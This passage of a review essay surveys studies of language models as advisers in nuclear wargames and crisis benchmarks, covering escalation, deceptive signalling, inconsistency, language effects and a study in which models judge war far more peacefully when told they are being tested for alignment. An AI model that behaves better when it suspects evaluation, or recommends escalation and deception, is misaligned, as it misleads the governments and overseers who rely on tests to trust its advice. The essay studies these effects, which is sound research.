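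Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about an imminent enemy attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other.

No model surrendered or made even a symbolic concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened in 45 moves, or about 7% of the total.

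The game gave the models little reason to compromise or back down. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and civilian deaths did not affect who won, so, unlike in Fearon's theory, no compromise could leave both sides better off. The scenarios also included warnings that backing down would drive away allies or encourage further challenges. The scoring of threats favoured nuclear use, because a threat against cities gained its full amount of territory only after one side had crossed the tactical nuclear threshold.

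The models' records depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Excluding the games that models played against themselves, they were:

| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could safely take territory from it. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline, and all six of its wins came in those games. If deadlines made no difference, the chance of the wins falling this way would be only about 3%, so luck is an unlikely explanation, although the number of games is small.

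The effect of the deadline itself is harder to determine. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, and those scenarios also tended to raise the stakes. In one, losing meant the destruction of the regime, and in another, the side that hesitated faced annihilation. GPT-5.2 may have responded to the stakes as much as to the shortage of time. Either way, a government that had tested it only in slow-moving crises would have expected a cautious adviser.

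In 18 of the study's 21 games (86%), the program's random accident occurred at least once. The Jerusalem Post reported this figure as the share of simulations in which the models' aggression exceeded their own stated limits and contributed to unintended escalation. The models affected the figure only by choosing nuclear-level actions, each of which carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident. At 10%, a game with 20 such actions would have an 88% chance of at least one accident.

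After an accident, the program prompted the models to consider telling the opponent that the escalation was unintended, but none ever did. Their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, which Payne compares with the human tendency to attribute behaviour to character and overlook circumstances. The comparison is a little harsh, because the models often deliberately did more than they had signalled, so opponents would often have been right to assume that an action was deliberate.

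### Forecasts, bluffs and self-assessment

The recorded forecasts give a rough measure of how well the models predicted a rival's next move. Payne scored the actions on a scale, hidden from the models, where all-out conventional war was 100, a limited nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate a rival's aggression, while Gemini tended to overestimate it.

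These averages are hard to judge because the study doesn't compare them with the results of a simple rule, such as assuming that the opponent will repeat its last move. Such a rule might do well in a long, quiet game. Despite the averages, between 6% and 11% of forecasts, depending on the model, were at least 200 points too low, an error large enough for a model to expect a conventional attack when its opponent was preparing a nuclear threat.

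The models relied on an opponent's reputation, which misled them when the opponent's incentives changed. Near the end of one deadline game, Claude was close to total victory over GPT-5.2. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a recent nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini observed that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might conceal a real strike, but still forecast only another threat.

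The evidence of deception is mixed. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than its signals, and at higher levels 60% were. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, which fits the pattern. But accidents could occur only at nuclear levels, so they may explain some of the gaps. Players also had to choose a signal and an action separately, which invited them all to consider a mismatch.

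In a game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then announced an expanded nuclear campaign and chose exactly that. The program's accident rule escalated this choice to all-out nuclear war, so the attack looked like an ambush although the model had not bluffed.

Some of the models' most striking reasoning echoes their instructions. Gemini wrote that it projected "an image of unpredictable bravado" while calculating coldly underneath, which resembles Richard Nixon's "madman theory", in which a leader gains by seeming irrational. Gemini was playing Beta, and its instructions described Beta's leader as unpredictable and his decision-making as intuitive "with bravado". Payne replies that the models played both countries and that each kept its own pattern of behaviour in either role. That is a fair defence of the differences in how they acted,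 but it doesn't show that quotations like this one reflect more than the instructions.

The games about a shift in power have a similar problem. In all of them, models argued for acting before an opportunity closed. In the theory of preventive war, only the declining state has a reason to hurry, but rising powers in these games also pressed for immediate gains. Claude, playing a rising power, cited the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not return. It was following its instructions, although the strategic logic of its position favoured waiting.

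Claude's response to a warning of imminent attack is better evidence of judgement. In the scenario, players read that the enemy might launch within hours and that they faced certain destruction unless they struck first. Claude pointed out that its intelligence had significant gaps, and that acting on a false warning could cause the war it wanted to prevent. It first pulled its forces back, and later won by escalating gradually. Gemini received the same warning in a game against GPT-5.2 and chose all-out nuclear war. A government deciding whether to strike first would have received opposite advice from the two models.

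The models often assessed themselves accurately, but this made little difference to what they did. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, and on the same turn it threatened to destroy its opponent's cities. GPT-5.2 wrote that it could judge its own uncertainty but had not used this to improve its predictions, and it kept making the same mistakes. An adviser's warning about its own limits is therefore a weak safeguard if the adviser does not take it into account in its recommendations.

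The models also rated their confidence in each forecast as high, medium or low. The study doesn't report how often the forecasts at each level came true, so it can't show whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

It is also unclear how much the written reasoning shaped the actions. The program made each model write its assessment first and then fed that text into the later stages. The model therefore didn't invent the reasoning afterwards to justify its action, but the reasoning may still have had no effect on the choice. A researcher could test this by rewriting the assessment before the final stage and checking whether the action changes.

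### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

A model may escalate because it tends to do so across many situations, or because the game's objectives and options make escalation the best move for any competent player. Telling these explanations apart requires changing either the model or the game while keeping the other fixed.

Some games differed only in which models played. In the scenario about keeping allies, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. One between GPT-5.2 and Claude reached a nuclear attack on a homeland military base in 19 turns. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These are single games, but the rules and scenario were the same, so they suggest that the models differ. The contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base also suggests this, and suggests that training on human feedback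 made a large difference.

Earlier tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma add some support. Cooperation can benefit a player over many rounds, though not in a single one, because a player who cheats now may suffer for it later. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected almost 32,000 decisions from models in these games. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who cheated. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did very badly against hostile opponents, while Anthropic's adapted to the situation. The nuclear games showed similar differences between the companies' later models. A trait that appears in two different games is more likely to belong to the model, although both games rewarded players for taking advantage of an opponent's restraint.

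Researchers have also tested the effect of changing a model's objective. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame in which AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed nations with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The designers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour, and the players avoided both war and demonstrations. In the third version, the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

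League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than a model's disposition, but they ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't tell the two explanations apart. Unlike the earlier nuclear tournament, their game had no set goals and no menu of options, and either difference could explain the restraint. Comparing the second and third versions is more informative, because the only change they report is Red's new goal. If more runs gave the same result, this would be strong evidence that one instruction can lead a restrained player to use nuclear weapons.

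The second version is also relevant to whether new weapons themselves cause wars. Red gained an advantage and did not use it, and Blue did not attack to remove it. A few runs of one game can't answer the question, but the result fits Jervis's view that a state's aims matter as much as its weapons.

Nations' goals may affect how often they attack more than how much they arm. When Rivera and colleagues removed the goals, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions, but its average escalation score did not change significantly and the general trend in military capacity remained. The simulation still described the nations' past relations, including some quarrels, so the nations still had reasons to distrust each other.

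In some experiments, the rules and instructions leave little room for a model's own disposition to affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests models as advisers to a country that is competing with a rival for a resource, and tells each model that its leaders expect it "to WIN". Moving higher on the escalation scale than the rival gains a larger share of the resource. Only the adviser's country has nuclear weapons, and launching them eliminates the rival and wins at once. A model that recommends a launch may simply have understood the rules. Its answer shows that it was willing to put the objective above the lives of the rival's people, but not that it misjudged the threat.

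Instructions can also reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the eight-nation simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, starting with no incident and testing each of several changes in ten runs. With the original settings, the average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, cut the score by 48%, to 3.33. Asking the model to write down ways to reduce risk through de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57%, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear strikes. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28%.

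The least effective change was a 50-word summary of research on escalation, which lowered the score by only 8%. The summary warned that adversaries may see offensive capabilities as threatening, which is the central point of the security dilemma, but it did much less than telling the model to look for ways to de-escalate. That request and the lower temperature each also reduced posturing, the category that includes arming, by more than 40%.

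Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a user can easily make a model more peaceful with 50 words, but not that its advice improves. They did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that always offered to disarm would score very well even if its country were then invaded. Escalation scores still rose during the 14 days, though less steeply. A user could presumably also make a model more aggressive with a different 50 words.

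The list of options itself affects the scores. Of the 27 actions in the eight-nation simulation, 12 counted as escalation and only six as de-escalation. A player who chose at random would score about 12 points per action, or about 36 for three actions in a day. No model averaged that much, so by this measure all of them were restrained, although their scores were positive from the first day and the researchers reasonably describe this as escalation. None of these experiments changed only the balance between escalatory and peaceful options. Rivera and colleagues came closest when they removed the option of sending messages, which did not significantly change the average escalation score. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) does at least cover a wider range of problems, including arms control and non-proliferation as well as escalation.

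In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) look to training text to explain why models have trouble de-escalating simulated crises. They argue that the literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to end a war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Governments express their doubts in private, where companies collecting training text can't find them.

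This is plausible and could explain why no model in the nuclear tournament conceded anything. But it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 had the same training in the games where it was passive and the games where it used nuclear weapons. The training text may supply the moves a model considers, while the objective and the deadline affect which one it picks. Developers could test the idea by training two copies of a model, one with many more accounts of crises that ended in compromise.

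Panda and Reddie also argue that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, and that a game without people produces data only about models. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that even a model that could imitate human decisions would not capture how strange people are. These objections are serious for anyone using such games to predict whether real governments would arm against a neighbour's drones. They matter much less for judging AI advisers, because a government then needs to know how the model behaves.

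Even then, part of the behaviour may come from how the referee decides what each move leads to. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that in open-ended wargames a model's text can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. Two of Matlin's five failure modes are that the workings of this refereeing may be hidden and that it may itself cause escalation. In the eight-nation simulation, for example, GPT-3.5 wrote the daily account of events for every model. If it described an ordinary exercise as a provocation, the nations would have responded to a threat that GPT-3.5 had created.

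Matlin's other three failure modes are "decision laundering", "role collapse" and "failure of strategic imagination". The first term suggests that people present a decision they have already made as the finding of a neutral simulation. Matlin proposes that no wargame run with language models should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case, which is a documented, auditable argument that the game is safe to use for that purpose. Until a game has one, its proper use is to look for faults in the models.

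Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) raises the possibility that the companies' best models might have played the nuclear games differently. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) indicates that models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

A better experiment would put several models through the same crisis, telling some players to win and others to keep their country safe, and having some choose moves from a list and others write their own. Each model would play every combination of these conditions, and at least one version would include a deal that left both sides better off. Differences between models that persisted across all the versions would be good evidence that the models have different dispositions. Changes that appeared in every model would be due to the game. With three models,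 two aims, two ways of choosing moves and 30 runs of each combination, this would take 360 games, about 17 times as many as in the nuclear tournament.

A government would still have to test its own adviser with its own instructions. Officials who ask a model how to settle a border dispute on their terms give it much the same objective that League and Dawson gave Red.

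## Single decisions put to language models

A model's choices in a wargame depend on its own tendencies, but also on its opponent's moves, the referee's rulings and earlier turns. Researchers can remove most of the other influences by describing one situation, asking one question and recording the answer. They can then change a single fact, such as the chance of victory, and ask again thousands of times.

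The disadvantage of single-decision tests is that the scenario ends when the model answers. No rival arms in response, so one question can't reveal a security dilemma or a war that grows out of small steps. The model can't ask for better intelligence, wait a week or make a conditional offer unless the researcher has listed that option. Such a test can show whether a model weighs costs and odds consistently, but not how well it predicts a rival's reactions.

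The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, was an early large test of single decisions. Some of its questions about escalation offered two answers, to escalate or to look for a way out. Others added a threat or show of force as a middle option. A model that would choose a show of force looks either peaceful or aggressive on a two-answer question, because the middle option is missing.

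### Nuclear arming, arms control and sabotage

The same think tank produced *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* with the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, drawing on published research and databases of past disputes. Seventy-six are about escalation, and the rest are divided equally among acquiring nuclear weapons, joining arms-control agreements and acting against another state's nuclear programme.

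The researchers put different real states into each scenario and added sentences to many of them, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models, acting as advisers on nuclear decisions, answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. The questions have no correct answers, so the results show what the models tend to recommend, not how well they judge threats.

| Model | Declined arms control | Chose middle intervention | Chose nuclear threat or use | Gave same escalation answer in all five runs |
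|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 51% | 10% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 59% | 20% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 41% | 58% | 8% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 55% | 13% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 60% | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 67% | 15% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48% | 60% | 10% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52% | 58% | 16% | 37% |

Each model advised against acquiring nuclear weapons in about 99% or more of its answers, and Claude, ERNIE and Gemini did so every time. In one scenario, Japan faces several threatening neighbours, and influential soldiers and scientists want a bomb. ERNIE recommended against building one, partly because doing so could start a regional arms race.

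In the eight-nation simulation, by contrast, military capacity rose with every model. The two results are compatible because most countries have formally agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, while buying ordinary weapons breaks no treaty. The models' restraint about nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence of what they would recommend on drones or missiles.

The 99% figure is also limited evidence for two reasons. First, every prompt about acquiring weapons included an official's opinion, which in the Japanese example was a concern about violating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The researchers ran no version without such an opinion, so its effect is unknown. Second, an adviser that gives the same answer in every case shows no sign of distinguishing a mild threat from a severe one. Among the states with listed results, the largest exception was Iran, which the models advised to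 seek nuclear weapons in 5% of answers, but the differences between states were not statistically significant.

The models cooperated far less often on arms control. GLM declined to cooperate in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 cooperated more often than not. In one scenario, Russia faces pressure on environmental and health grounds to join a nuclear test ban, but its weapons officials warn that the ban would hold back their work. The added sentence about rivals possibly gaining an advantage favours refusal in this case.

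The questions also allowed only a yes or a no. When the researchers repeated a few of them with "None of the above" as an extra choice, 14 of the 24 answers on arms control were "None of the above", and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. This check covered only three scenarios, but suggests that many of the refusals were objections to the terms offered, and that the models would have continued negotiating if they could.

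Advice not to build a bomb and advice not to sign a treaty would both leave a state's arsenal as it is, so a simple preference for the status quo could explain both. It can't explain all the answers, however, because the models often recommended action against other states' nuclear programmes.

These questions, the closest in the benchmark to preventive attack, offered three levels of intervention. In the example in the appendix, an unstable regime has bought nuclear material on the black market. "No intervention" means taking no action, "middle intervention" means a covert operation to sabotage nuclear production, and "high intervention" means a military operation against the facilities. (The appendix appears to attach the texts for the highest and lowest levels to each other's labels. If the data contain the same mistake, those two results are reversed for this scenario, but the middle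 one is unaffected.)

Every model chose middle intervention in more than half of its answers. The share of high-intervention answers ranged from under 1% for Claude to 9% for DeepSeek. The label "middle" understates the seriousness of sabotaging another country's programme, which is a small preventive attack of the deniable kind that Mueller considers hardest to deter.

The list of options probably encouraged this choice, since sabotage was the only listed action short of bombing. The scenario mentions diplomatic and economic measures, but none of its three options includes them. In one recorded answer, DeepSeek chose a nonexistent fourth option and recommended diplomacy and economic pressure. As in the arms-control questions, every prompt also had an added sentence. Here it described nuclear proliferation as a threat to security.

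The models recommended high intervention in 22% of answers when the acting state was Israel, 9% when it was the United States and 4% when it was China. Israel has bombed a nuclear facility before, at Osirak, so the answers may have reflected that history as much as an assessment of the case.

### Nuclear threats and the states that make them

The escalation questions offered five answers: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force. In one scenario, China has destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. Gemini rejected an immediate nuclear attack as disproportionate and recommended a nuclear threat to set a clear limit.

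Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of a model's answers, compared with 40% if a model chose at random. Nearly all were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never chose it. Gemini had the highest share of answers recommending no escalation (58%) but also the highest share recommending nuclear use (1.9%), so an average would describe its behaviour poorly. The two models with the most nuclear answers, GLM and DeepSeek, are Chinese, but so is ERNIE, which had the fewest.

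King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of Payne's crisis games, far above the rate of less than 2% for single decisions. Part of the gap arises because each game contained about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. To reach 95%, the chance per decision would have to be about 9%. The remaining difference must come from the models, the rules, and the way conflict builds up from one turn to the next.

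Changing the state a model advised, with the scenario otherwise the same, affected its answers more than most changes of wording did. On average, the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. GLM's rate was 55% for North Korea and just under 10% for Israel.

This may not be a bias. Pakistan's strategy is to threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so an adviser that accounts for this should answer differently for Pakistan. In the small follow-up with the extra option, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

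The researchers asked what North Korea should do, but the models, trained on news and strategic writing, may instead have predicted what it would do. A government might use one system for both advice and forecasts about rivals, which call for different answers. If the system has learned an exaggerated view of a rival's recklessness, its forecasts will overstate the threat and strengthen the case for arming. Researchers could check for this by asking both questions about each scenario and comparing the forecasts with what happened in past crises.

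The researchers also made the description more alarming by adding one sentence that called the situation a threat to the state's survival and another that said some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. Nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. An intelligence file that repeats a hawkish colleague's view may therefore be enough to make some AI advisers more hawkish.

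### Asking the same question again

Officials may well consult an adviser only once about a decision. In the benchmark, all five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. On 11%, it recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear option in another.

The 43% figure makes the models look less consistent than they are. If a model had an 85% chance of giving its usual answer each time, all five runs would match in only 44% of cases. The researchers also shuffled the options before every run, so some of the disagreement may come from the changes in order. Llama, for example, chose the arms-control option listed second 65% of the time. There are no human answers to the same questions, so we don't know whether a group of experts would have been more consistent.

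Still, officials could easily misuse this much variation. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time, an official who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and could show colleagues only that answer. A ministry could guard against this by running each important question many times and reporting how often the model gave each answer. But consistency alone would not make the advice good. Gemini gave the most consistent escalation advice and also chose nuclear use most often.

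*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) had already found large variation in the free-form advice of five older models. The models advised the US president on a crisis with China over Taiwan. For each model, the researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt, compared every pair, and repeated this 20 times.

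The researchers' score is 0 for two identical texts and about 1 for two unrelated ones. To calibrate it, they altered ordinary texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and changing the meaning while keeping similar wording gave 0.37. They treated any score above 0.25 as a sign of some difference in meaning. All five models scored above 0.25, and the four OpenAI models still did when the researchers made their output much less random.

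A high score does not always mean contradictory advice. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first answer recommended talks through the United Nations, the withdrawal of a damaged destroyer and no further deployments. The second recommended a closed UN session, a hotline to the other government and $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences. A president could carry out most of the recommendations in both answers. The score measures how much two texts differ in content, so it counts differences in emphasis as well as differences as large as a choice between peace and war.

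The researchers also turned off the models' randomness and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. The paper's summary emphasises that rewording can cause more inconsistency than randomness does, but the detailed results show a weaker effect. Rewording alone caused much less inconsistency than the models' normal level of randomness, and about as much as a very low level. Changing the countries, the crisis or the model's role caused more inconsistency than rewording alone, though some of the extra variation could be reasonable, since different crises may call for different advice.

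### Reasoning in another language

Changing the language had a much larger effect on some models in Rian Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. In its game, only the adviser's country has nuclear weapons, and the model chooses only the last move, after nine rounds of rising pressure. Touchent tested nine models in four languages, with 30 runs of each combination, and varied how badly the country needed a nuclear launch to win.

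Even when its country was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with English prompts, but in none with Japanese prompts. When the two countries were level, its launch rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese, but when only a launch could bring victory, it fell only from 97% to 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when its country was ahead, in 13% of runs instead of 53%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

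Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Without any such instruction, the rate in English had been 40%, so telling the model to write out its analysis in the language it was already using more than doubled the launch rate.

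One possible explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. Claude's Japanese answers often mentioned civilian lives or moral cost, which the prompt did not. Even in English, when its country was ahead, Claude launched in one of the 13 runs where it used moral vocabulary and 11 of the 17 where it didn't. However, Touchent chose the list of moral words after reading the answers, and a Claude model translated the prompts. The moral language may also accompany a decision against launching without causing it.

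If the effect holds outside this game, two allies that consult the same model in their own languages could receive different advice about the same crisis, and testing the model only in English would not reveal the difference.

How often a model chooses nuclear use depends heavily on the question. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's game, but chose nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 escalation answers in the larger benchmark. Touchent's prompt, unlike the benchmark's, sets winning as the goal. It also presents the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. Neither figure measures GPT-5.2's general willingness to use nuclear weapons.

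### Which facts lead a model to recommend war

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) isolated which facts led models to favour force, which was difficult even with the 400 scenarios in the earlier CSIS benchmark. It used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a case at once to measure how much each one affects the decision. Seven facts about a possible military intervention could each be high or low, giving 128 combinations. Six models rated their support for intervening in each combination ten times, from 0 to 100.

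Support rose by an average of 13 points when the odds of victory were high and by 14 when domestic support was high. Military deaths, civilian deaths at home, civilian deaths abroad, economic damage and international sanctions each lowered support by only about 4 to 6 points, but together they lowered it by 26, almost cancelling the 27 points added by high odds of victory and high domestic support.

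The models agreed more about which facts mattered than about whether to intervene. Average support ranged from 3 for GPT-5 to 40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. GPT-5's answers were mostly zero, so the experiment gives little evidence of how it weighed the facts.

Giving more weight to the odds than to any one cost can be reasonable, because the odds matter a lot when the prize is large. The model also has to interpret "high" and "low" costs for itself, and might take "high" casualties to mean hundreds or hundreds of thousands. The weight on domestic support is harder to defend, because public backing may help a country keep fighting but doesn't make the decision to go to war a wise one.

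Chupilkin also replaced the words with numbers, while keeping the other facts favourable to war. GPT-5 mini's support fell as foreign civilian deaths rose, and reached zero at 100,000. The size of the economic damage made no measurable difference, although the same model had supported interventions less when the damage was described as "high". It apparently reacted to the word but not to the figure. On economic damage, it therefore failed the simple test that support for an attack should fall as the expected harm rises.

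GPT-5's support for war depended heavily on the war's stated purpose. Its average support was 3 both when the prompt gave no purpose and when the purpose was to secure strategic interests amid great-power competition. The average rose to 14.5 for a pre-emptive attack to remove an imminent nuclear threat, and to nearly 20 for defending an ally or preventing atrocities. At least half of the answers about the nuclear threat were still zero, but they ranged up to 100.

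An earlier version of the study, which used the older GPT-4o mini, tested the effect of a closing window of opportunity, the usual motive for preventive war. The closing window had a significant effect in only two of five scenarios. The models in Payne's crisis games did press for early action, but their instructions encouraged it.

### Telling a model that it is being tested

Chupilkin repeated the experiment in 2026 with 20 newer models, in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*. Each model played a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy. Chupilkin set five factors to either high or low: the odds of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. In half of the runs, Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" at the beginning.

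Average willingness to start the war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100. Every model's score fell, with drops ranging from 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 27 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose average went from 26.8 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the odds of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, and civilian victims on the other three. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect on 12. This was mostly because other facts lost weight. The answers given with the sentence were bunched near zero, so Chupilkin rescaled each model's answers to give both sets the same spread. On that scale, the weight on civilian victims hardly changed, while the weight on success fell by about 30% and the weight on domestic support by half. The weights on military victims and economic cost also fell.

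These results don't prove that the models were hiding their real views, because the sentence mentions human values and a model could treat it as a request to apply them. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceptive, and notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of "tested" from that of "human values". A researcher could separate the two by announcing a test of something else, such as strategic skill, or by mentioning human values without a test.

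Either explanation creates a problem for other tests of this kind. Models can sometimes recognise a test without being told, and a short invented scenario with lettered options looks much more like an exam than a request from a defence ministry. If a model gives more peaceful answers when it suspects a test, the nuclear benchmark may understate how often it would recommend nuclear threats in real use. Chupilkin's lower-pressure version has the same weakness, because it also asks for a score based on five labelled facts, so the figure of 20.7 is not the models' true willingness to start a war. A prompt that presents the decision as a game to be won could instead overstate how aggressive a model would be in real use.

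Comparisons between models may also be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was more warlike than average unless it was told it was being tested. A ministry that announced the purpose of its test might therefore choose this model as one of the most peaceful. The same model chose nuclear use more often than any other in the nuclear benchmark.

Results from changing one fact within a test are more reliable, because both versions look equally like a test. The difference between advice for North Korea and for the United States is unlikely to disappear just because a model recognises an evaluation. But the difference could grow or shrink, since Chupilkin's sentence changed how much weight models gave to the facts as well as their overall scores.

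A government could deal with much of this by testing a model before relying on it. It could ask the questions with and without the announcement, in every language its officials work in, and place some of them inside realistic files without an obvious list of options. Running the whole nuclear benchmark with and without Chupilkin's sentence, in two languages, would take about 1.5 million responses. If the model's advice changed greatly between versions, officials would at least know which conditions to control.

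Putting the sentence into every prompt as a safeguard would probably make the advice more peaceful, but the advice would also depend less on the odds of success, military losses and economic cost. In the extreme case, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's answers were close to zero almost regardless of the facts, so a government could no longer use them to judge which of two wars would be worse.

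## People and models given the same problem

A model that recommends a nuclear threat in 10% of its answers might be more or less hawkish than the officials it advises. Researchers have to give people and models the same problem to find out.

Studies that give people and models the same problem can compare their accuracy or their willingness to use force. Researchers can score accuracy against actual events or a game's rules, but willingness to use force has no correct answer, so a model that fires more often than experts do doesn't necessarily have worse judgement.

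### Experts and models in a Taiwan Strait crisis

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 107 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds and divided them into 21 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis in 2026, when an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

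In the first move, the teams decided when the ships could fire and how much to rely on a new AI weapon. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. In the second move, every team, whatever it had advised, learned that the president had set the weapon to fire automatically and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. The teams then recommended a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

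GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old, played the same game separately. In the main version, a single model wrote the whole discussion among a six-person team, using backgrounds drawn from the real players, and then wrote the team's choices. The researchers ran 80 games with each configuration.

GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. These counts may overstate the agreement, because the researchers counted a match whenever they found no statistically significant difference. If half of 21 teams choose an action, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points, so fairly large differences could be counted as matches.

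In the first move, the models were more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon. GPT-3.5 favoured fully automatic fire, while GPT-4 favoured letting the weapon choose targets and leaving the firing to people. Both models also favoured holding fire unless fired upon. In the second move, the models were more likely than the experts to recommend a surge in defence production, the game's closest equivalent to a military build-up. But they also offered China economic incentives more often, and the researchers found no clear pattern of greater aggression in that move.

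Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels in about 17 more games per 100, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. The model may have given more weight to protecting American lives, which ranked higher. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it became less likely to choose two of the rules that restricted firing.

The study's results are more mixed than Payne's later summary that the models were significantly more aggressive than the human players. Lamparth and colleagues measured overall aggressiveness by subtracting de-escalatory actions from aggressive ones. On this measure, the models were less aggressive than the experts when they stated their choices without writing a discussion first, and adding the discussion brought them closer to the experts' level. The measure counts 16 of the 21 actions as aggressive, including defending and gathering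 foreign intelligence, so even a team that chose at random would look aggressive.

Both models, like the experts, responded differently when China's posture changed, although Payne also wrote that the models could not account for differences between opponents. Describing every member of their own team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the models' choices. This is a serious fault in a tool for simulating people, but it matters less for an adviser, which doesn't have to impersonate anyone.

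The simulated discussions were poor because players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions emphasised that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", although GPT-4's discussions were better than GPT-3.5's. An official who asked such a model to stage a debate between a hawk and a dove might therefore find that the two mostly agree.

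### Newer models and student teams

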